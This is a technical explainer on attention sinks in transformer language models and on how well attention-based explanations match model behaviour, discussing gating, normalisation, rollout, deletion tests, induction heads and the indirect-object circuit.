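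The most direct evidence for the no-op account comes from giving heads another place to put unused attention. Gu and colleagues added an extra slot to each head, with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2 per cent to zero, while 73.3 per cent had one on the added slot. The loss hardly changed (3.72 instead of 3.73). When they gave the slot a fixed value vector with a large norm instead, the sink moved back to the first token.

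They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1. Only 0.4 per cent of heads then had a sink, but rescaling the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the figure back up to 30.2 per cent. In models with a billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 instead of 3.07). The requirement that the weights sum to 1 therefore seems to be a major cause of sinks.

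### Protection against over-mixing

The no-op account describes what a sink does for one head. Sinks may also help the model as a whole. Repeated attention makes tokens' vectors more alike, as in rank collapse, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks slow this by keeping many heads nearly inactive. They expected larger models and longer contexts to need stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention rises from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones.

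They also changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. This fits their account, but removing a token the model relies on could disturb it in other ways.

One head in Gemma's first layer shows how the two accounts fit together. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. On most tokens, the head is therefore a no-op and mixes in almost nothing.

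### Testing the accounts against each other

Sun and colleagues trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each sublayer's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Use a tanh function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
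| Add a gate to each head that depends on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Add a gate to each head that is the same for all inputs | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Reduce the width of the heads from 128 to 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Sinks and massive activations can exist without each other. With tanh, sinks become more common even though massive activations nearly disappear. Training only on later positions makes the largest activations up to ten times larger but removes most of the sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. They can therefore help form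 a sink, but the effect of suppressing them differs between architectures.

The effects of two kinds of gate support the no-op account. Both multiply the head's output by a number between 0 and 1. If this number depends on the input, the gate can reduce the output directly, and the head no longer needs a sink. A gate that is the same for all inputs can't reduce the output for only some tokens, so the sink remains.

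The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks protect against over-mixing. If sinks formed mainly because of long contexts, a model that only had to predict at late positions should need them most. Sun and colleagues conclude instead that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. They also found nearly as many sinks with a maximum context of 256 tokens (42.1 per cent) as with 4,096. Barbero and colleagues, whose models were much smaller, did not. A sink still limits mixing whenever a head uses it, but on this evidence, limiting mixing in long texts is probably a side effect rather than the main reason sinks form.

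### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had already shown that gates work at scale. If Y is the output of a head before the output matrix and X the normalised vector at the attending position, the gated output is

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

where W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. The average attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in layer 21 from 83 to 4 per cent. Gating also improved the models. In one with 15 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, whereas spending the same number of extra parameters on more heads lowered it only to 5.953.

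The placement of the gate matters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment that gated the values instead of the head output. The largest activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still got 29.7 per cent of the attention. A gate on a value depends on the attended token, so it can't turn a head down for only some attending positions.

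### Sinks in GPT-2 without normalisation

The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to work without normalisation provide another test of whether sinks need a long first-token vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium, this vector's length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, which makes it nearly ten times as long as the vectors at other positions. Without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers. Yet the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent.

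The vector's length is therefore not the whole cause. This makes sense, because the original heads only received the vector's direction. If fine-tuning shortened the vector but roughly preserved its direction, the old query and key matrices would still produce high scores. Baroni and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their models had also learned to use sinks before they lost normalisation, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained without normalisation from the start would develop as many. Sun and colleagues' tanh model did develop sinks from scratch, but tanh also limits the size of a head's inputs.

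### What sinks do to the diagnostics

On an attention map, a sink is a bright vertical stripe that makes all other weights hard to see. It also distorts summary scores. Suppose that two heads at position C have these weights:

| Head | S | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, mostly active | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Head 2, mostly idle | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

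Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, and researchers often read a low value as a sign of focus. By this measure, the idle head is the more focused one. The entropy splits into two parts:

H = h(αₛ) + (1 − αₛ) H_rest

where h(αₛ) is the entropy of the choice between S and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the rescaled weights on the other tokens. A head that puts 0.9 on S and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 tokens has an entropy of only 1.02, compared with 6.91 without S. It is better to report αₛ and H_rest separately.

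Sinks also strengthen rollout's bias towards the first tokens in left-to-right models. Any score that reaches the first token stays there, so if every position gave it 40.3 per cent of its attention in all 12 layers, as the average head does in GPT-2, rollout would assign it

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.403)¹² ≈ 0.93

or 93 per cent of the total, even if its transformed values were zero.

### Do the usual corrections work?

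The simplest correction is to drop the first token, either from the input or from the attention map afterwards. Deleting it from the input changes the model's behaviour. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start token, deleting that token removed the sinks but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Leaving the first token out of the map doesn't affect the model, but the remaining weights no longer sum to 1, so many analyses rescale them.

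To see what rescaling does, let A, B and C have transformed values of length 1, the same in both heads, and let f(S) be zero:

| Method | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| Drop S, rescale each head, then average | – | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Average, then drop S and rescale | – | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Share of contributed length | 0 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

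Rescaling each head before averaging gives the idle head as much influence as the active one, which makes B look as important as A. Averaging before rescaling avoids this error, but rescaling still hides how active the heads were in total, so positions where every head is idle look the same as positions where every head is active. Leaving the weights unscaled preserves this information.

For rollout, adding the sink's weight to the position's own entry would be better, because a no-op leaves a token's vector unchanged. In the example, A's score in one layer would then be 0.18, whereas rescaling after averaging would give 0.37. Adding the weight this way still assumes the residual connection's share.

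Dropping only the first token also misses sinks elsewhere. In Llama models, full stops and line breaks can become sinks too. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that the sink moves between steps in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

Norm-based analysis discounts any token with a short transformed value, as it did for [SEP] in BERT, so it doesn't require a list of sinks. However, a sink's value can be short without being zero. In the diffusion model LLaDA, Zhang and colleagues measured an average value length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens. If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink with a value of that average length, the sink contributes a length of 2.1 (before the output matrix), while all the other tokens together contribute at most about 0.8. A norm-based map would still rank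 the sink first. In a left-to-right model, the first token's contribution points in nearly the same direction on every text, so one can treat it as a bias and report it separately.

Some sinks contribute content. In vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. The first group had values less than a fifth as long as usual, and setting these values to zero changed little. Removing the attention to these sinks was disruptive, as expected if the other tokens' weights then increase. The second group had values of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which they call broadcasting. Removing this contribution changed the model's output vectors. The two groups look alike on an attention map, so one should check the length of f(S) before dropping a sink.

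An analysis of a gated model has to include the gate in f(x), because the gate multiplies every token's contribution. The model's attention maps may show no sink, but a head with a sharp pattern can still contribute almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed.

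## Do attention-based explanations predict what full-size models do?

An attention sink can take most of a head's attention and contribute almost nothing to its output. Researchers test attention-based explanations against the behaviour of complete language models to find out how misleading attention is for ordinary words.

Researchers can test an attention-based explanation by changing the text. If the explanation ranks the right tokens highest, deleting those tokens should change the model's prediction, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. They can also leave the text alone, change the attention weights, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

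### What can go wrong in these tests

Deleting tokens produces text unlike anything in the training data. If only "gorgeous seductive" remains of a film review, the model's response partly reflects how odd the fragment is. Deleting almost any words also disturbs a prediction, so a large change means little unless deleting the same number of random words has a smaller effect. In some tests, the amount of text kept depends on the explanation, which favours explanations that keep more.

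Changing the attention weights instead of the text avoids unnatural inputs, but the model then runs with weights it would not normally produce. As we saw with a single head, more attention to a token lowers the output whenever the token's readout is below the head's average, because the added weight is taken from the other tokens. The same change can therefore raise the output of one head and lower that of another, and these effects may cancel when the heads are summed.

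### Moving attention towards function words

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks collect information from nearby words and relay it to later positions. If so, a model that attended more to these tokens might predict better. Dangal and Shakya added a constant δ to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers of GPT-2, Meta's OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA 3.2.

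With δ = 2, the largest value they tried, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens. (This is a relative increase, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT, not a share of all attention.) The table gives the largest effects on performance at any distance, in percentage points:

| Model | Random seeds | Overall effect | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
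| GPT-2 | 10 | none | 0.33 | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | mixed | 2.82 | 1.53 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 2 | none | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 2 | harmful | – | 5.03 |

OPT gained 1.6 points on average at short distances and lost 0.3 at long ones. The larger LLaMA lost 5.03 points with δ = 0.1, which can't directly raise any weight in a head by more than about 11 per cent. Such a large loss from a small change, with only two seeds, may well be noise.

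Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing and doesn't control it. Their experiment counts against the assumption that more attention to a useful kind of token leads to better predictions, but it doesn't show that attention weights have no effect. They applied the same bias to every head, so helpful and harmful changes could have cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, not at 40 to 90, where a lack of effect would matter most for their hypothesis.

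The size of the shift is puzzling too. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so attention to function words should have risen by far more than 24 per cent unless those words already received most of the attention. The starting value for OPT is the same as the average over all tokens at that distance, so the figure may include tokens other than function words.

Another experiment tested whether models retrieve distant facts less reliably if their attention falls more steeply with distance. Each text contained four facts with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the correct name above the other three. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5 per cent. Average attention was 82 per cent lower at that distance than at five tokens in OPT, and 90 per cent lower in LLaMA. The model whose attention fell less did better, as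 one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of what one would predict from attention.

The trend within each model is better evidence for their view. As the distance increased from 10 to 80 tokens, the success rate rose from 36.0 to 84.0 per cent in OPT and from 35.5 to 58.5 per cent in LLaMA, while average attention fell. However, the facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

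Inserting a new function word did help. When Dangal and Shakya added commas near clause boundaries, the probability of a target word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007 in GPT-2, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They infer that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get. This would fit the formula αf(x), in which the attention weight α has no effect if the vector f(x) is zero. But they inserted the content words at random positions, so the position of the commas may explain part of the difference.

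### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether an explanation picks out better tokens than chance would. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that the explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its prediction. Suppose a positive review scores 0.78, an empty text 0.50, and the words "gorgeous seductive" alone 0.72. The retention is then 0.22 / 0.28, or 79 per cent. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50 per cent.

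They removed tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts, which preserves the length. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged attention weights over all heads and layers. The table shows the mean win rate over the seven models, with the range in brackets:

| Task | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradient, deletion |
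|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence reviews | 57 (45–68) | 53 (46–60) | 47 (41–56) |
| Full film reviews | 69 (44–95) | 74 (38–96) | 65 (43–91) |
| Sentence inference | 73 (64–86) | 66 (43–78) | 59 (30–97) |
| News topics | 56 (48–71) | 54 (43–73) | 49 (39–61) |

Attention usually did better than choosing words at random, but often only by a little. When words were deleted, its win rate was below 50 per cent in 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 14 of 28 for gradients. In some of the failures, the gradient ranked an opening "a" above the adjectives that made a review positive.

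Changing how tokens are removed can reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on sentence inference, attention had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion but only 42.6 per cent with replacement, whereas the gradient scored 83.7 and 83.4 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention scored about 77 per cent with either method, which is much better evidence than the Llama result that attention picked out tokens the model used.

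The win rate also depends on the prompt's wording. For GPT-2's attention on single-sentence reviews, it ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent across five wordings. In sentence inference, GPT-2 chose the correct label only 31 to 34 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing among three labels. This isn't a good test of how an explanation would do on a model that can solve the task, even though an explanation can be faithful to a guess.

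Basu and Chakraborty also measured how much the highest-ranked tokens overlapped with the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. In three models, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04, so maps that highlighted these words were no more likely to be faithful.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

Both of Basu and Chakraborty's methods keep a fixed share of the tokens. Other tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off but lets explanations with higher scores keep more text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Attention in the last layer kept an average of 17 words and got 0.052 for preserving the prediction, while random scores kept 80 words and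 got 0.132.

They correct this by raising all of an explanation's scores to a power a, chosen so that

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢᵃ = π

where m is the number of tokens and π is the share to keep. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45 per cent of the tokens on average. With a = 1/2 they become 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60 per cent without changing the ranking.

Huang and Chan tested shares from 5 to 95 per cent and calculated the area under the resulting curve. In the "keep" test, the prediction should stay the same when high-scoring tokens are likely to remain. In the "remove" test, it should change when they are likely to disappear. Higher is better in both, and each figure is an average over five datasets:

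| Method | Llama 8B, keep | Llama 8B, remove | Mistral 7B, keep | Mistral 7B, remove | Llama 70B, keep | Llama 70B, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 | 0.593 | 0.420 |
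| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Value zeroing sets a token's representation to zero and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients.

With equal amounts of text, attention beats random scores in every column except removal in Llama 8B. The exception comes from a dataset of yes/no questions, whose values are unusually large. Without that dataset, attention averages 0.567 and random scores average 0.502. In the 70-billion-parameter model, attention ranks first among all the methods at keeping text and second at removing it. Raw attention therefore carries some information about which tokens matter, and there is no sign here that it carries less in larger models.

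However, the methods generally beat random scores only when π was above one half, so they may be better at finding the more useful half of a text than the few words that matter most.

When a test masks a token, the model also redistributes its attention over the remaining ones. Huang and Chan repeated the tests with all attention weights held at their original values to separate this effect from the loss of the token's content. Several methods then did better than attention, which Huang and Chan take as a sign that some tokens with large weights have little effect. The differences were small. In the keep test on Llama 8B, gradient times input scored 0.582 and attention scored 0.569.

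### Induction heads

Attention patterns have also led researchers to mechanisms that later tests confirmed. The best-known example is the induction head. If a text contains "vintage cars" and later "vintage" again, an induction head at the second "vintage" attends to "cars" and makes "cars" more likely as the next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). An attention map can show prefix matching but not copying.

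The evidence for copying comes from the value and output matrices. In small models without feed-forward layers, and leaving out layer normalisation, Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ and W_E W_V W_O W_U

As before, W_E contains the tokens' starting vectors and W_U produces the logits. The table on the left gives the attention score between any two tokens. The table on the right shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers each token's logit. If a head copies, attending to a token mostly raises that token's logit.

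These tables leave out the output of earlier heads, and an induction head depends on one of those heads. That earlier head writes information about the previous token into each position. The key at "cars" therefore contains information about "vintage", which the induction head's query matches.

This account predicts that a model with one layer can't have induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues found none. They then changed the keys so that each one could include part of the previous token's key:

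k′ⱼ = c kⱼ + (1 − c) kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own c between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text to improve their later predictions, which ordinary one-layer models hardly did. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. For large models, their evidence was mainly that induction heads and this ability appeared at the same time in training.

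Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the heads directly in two larger models. They ranked all heads by prefix matching on random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with averages. In a separate test they left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, by setting the scores of the relevant positions to minus infinity. One task was to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. The table shows accuracy with ten labelled examples in the prompt, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

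| Change | Llama 3 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Remove the top 1% of heads | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Block the pattern in the top 1% | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| Remove a random 1% | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Remove the top 3% of heads | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Block the pattern in the top 3% | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Remove a random 3% | 79.7 | 84.1 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads. Blocking the pattern did about as much damage as removing the heads, so most of what the induction heads contributed to the task depended on where they attended. In InternLM2, blocking the top 3 per cent did even more damage than removing them, probably because a blocked head must still attend to other positions and so writes the wrong information, whereas replacing its output with an average is fairly harmless.

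In Crosbie and Shutova's experiment, changing attention had the predicted effect, unlike in Dangal and Shakya's. Crosbie and Shutova changed a few selected heads, at positions chosen on the basis of a specific hypothesis, and compared the damage with that from changing other heads. A stricter control would block the same number of other positions in the same heads.

The experiments used prefix matching as a proxy for identifying induction heads and didn't verify that each head also copies. They also can't rule out other mechanisms. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) points to tasks that copying from the prompt can't solve, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo".

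### The indirect-object circuit

Another confirmed case is how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this with 26 heads in seven classes. These include the name movers from the ablation experiments and the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the name of the person giving the drink.

An attention map shows a name mover head at the last position attending to "Mary", but it doesn't show whether this makes "Mary" more or less likely. That requires looking at the head's output.

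Wang and colleagues found the circuit by intervening in the model. For example, they replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with random names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps what those sentences share. They then tested the whole explanation for faithfulness (whether the circuit performs the task as the full model does), completeness (whether it leaves out heads that matter) and minimality (whether it includes heads that don't). The results supported the explanation but showed that it still had gaps.

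Removing heads one group at a time would not have been enough, because the correct name keeps most of its lead when the name movers are removed. The ability that the circuit explains is also imperfect. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small completes 79.7 per cent of these sentences correctly.

Both accounts describe what particular heads do on many inputs of a certain kind. They don't rank the words in an individual text, so their success doesn't show that a heat map of averaged attention is accurate.

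### Raw weights and corrected measures

The three evaluations from 2026 mainly concern raw attention weights. Two of them (Dangal and Shakya; Basu and Chakraborty) averaged the weights over all heads and layers, while the third (Huang and Chan) used the last layer. None tested norm-based analysis, attention rollout, ALTI or DecompX, so the failures they found are not evidence against those methods.

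Two of Huang and Chan's methods come close to a corrected measure. Value zeroing measures what happens when a token's content disappears, so it takes account of more than the weight, but it scored almost the same as raw attention in the two smaller models and worse in the largest. Grad-ELLM multiplies each token's value by an attention-based weight and by the gradient of the chosen logit, a product that resembles weight times readout. It did better than attention at removing in all three models but slightly worse at keeping.

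The comparison gives Grad-ELLM an advantage, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers to include based on its results on each dataset and model. The version in the table also uses rescaled attention scores instead of the actual weights. Huang and Chan tried the actual weights in an ordinary deletion test on three classification tasks, where a higher score is better. Grad-ELLM scored 0.284 against 0.276 for raw attention in Llama 8B, but 0.270 against 0.302 in Mistral. When they instead added tokens back, starting with the highest-ranked, raw attention did better in both models. Including the values therefore does not always improve the explanation, at least in a method that sets negative contributions to zero.

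The evidence that ALTI and DecompX outperform gradients comes from BERT, and the comparison of information flow routes with AttnLRP used GPT-2 Small. None of these studies compares raw weights, contribution lengths, rollout and the vector-based methods on the same large language model, with random baselines and equal amounts of retained text. It is still unclear how much the corrections improve token rankings in such models.
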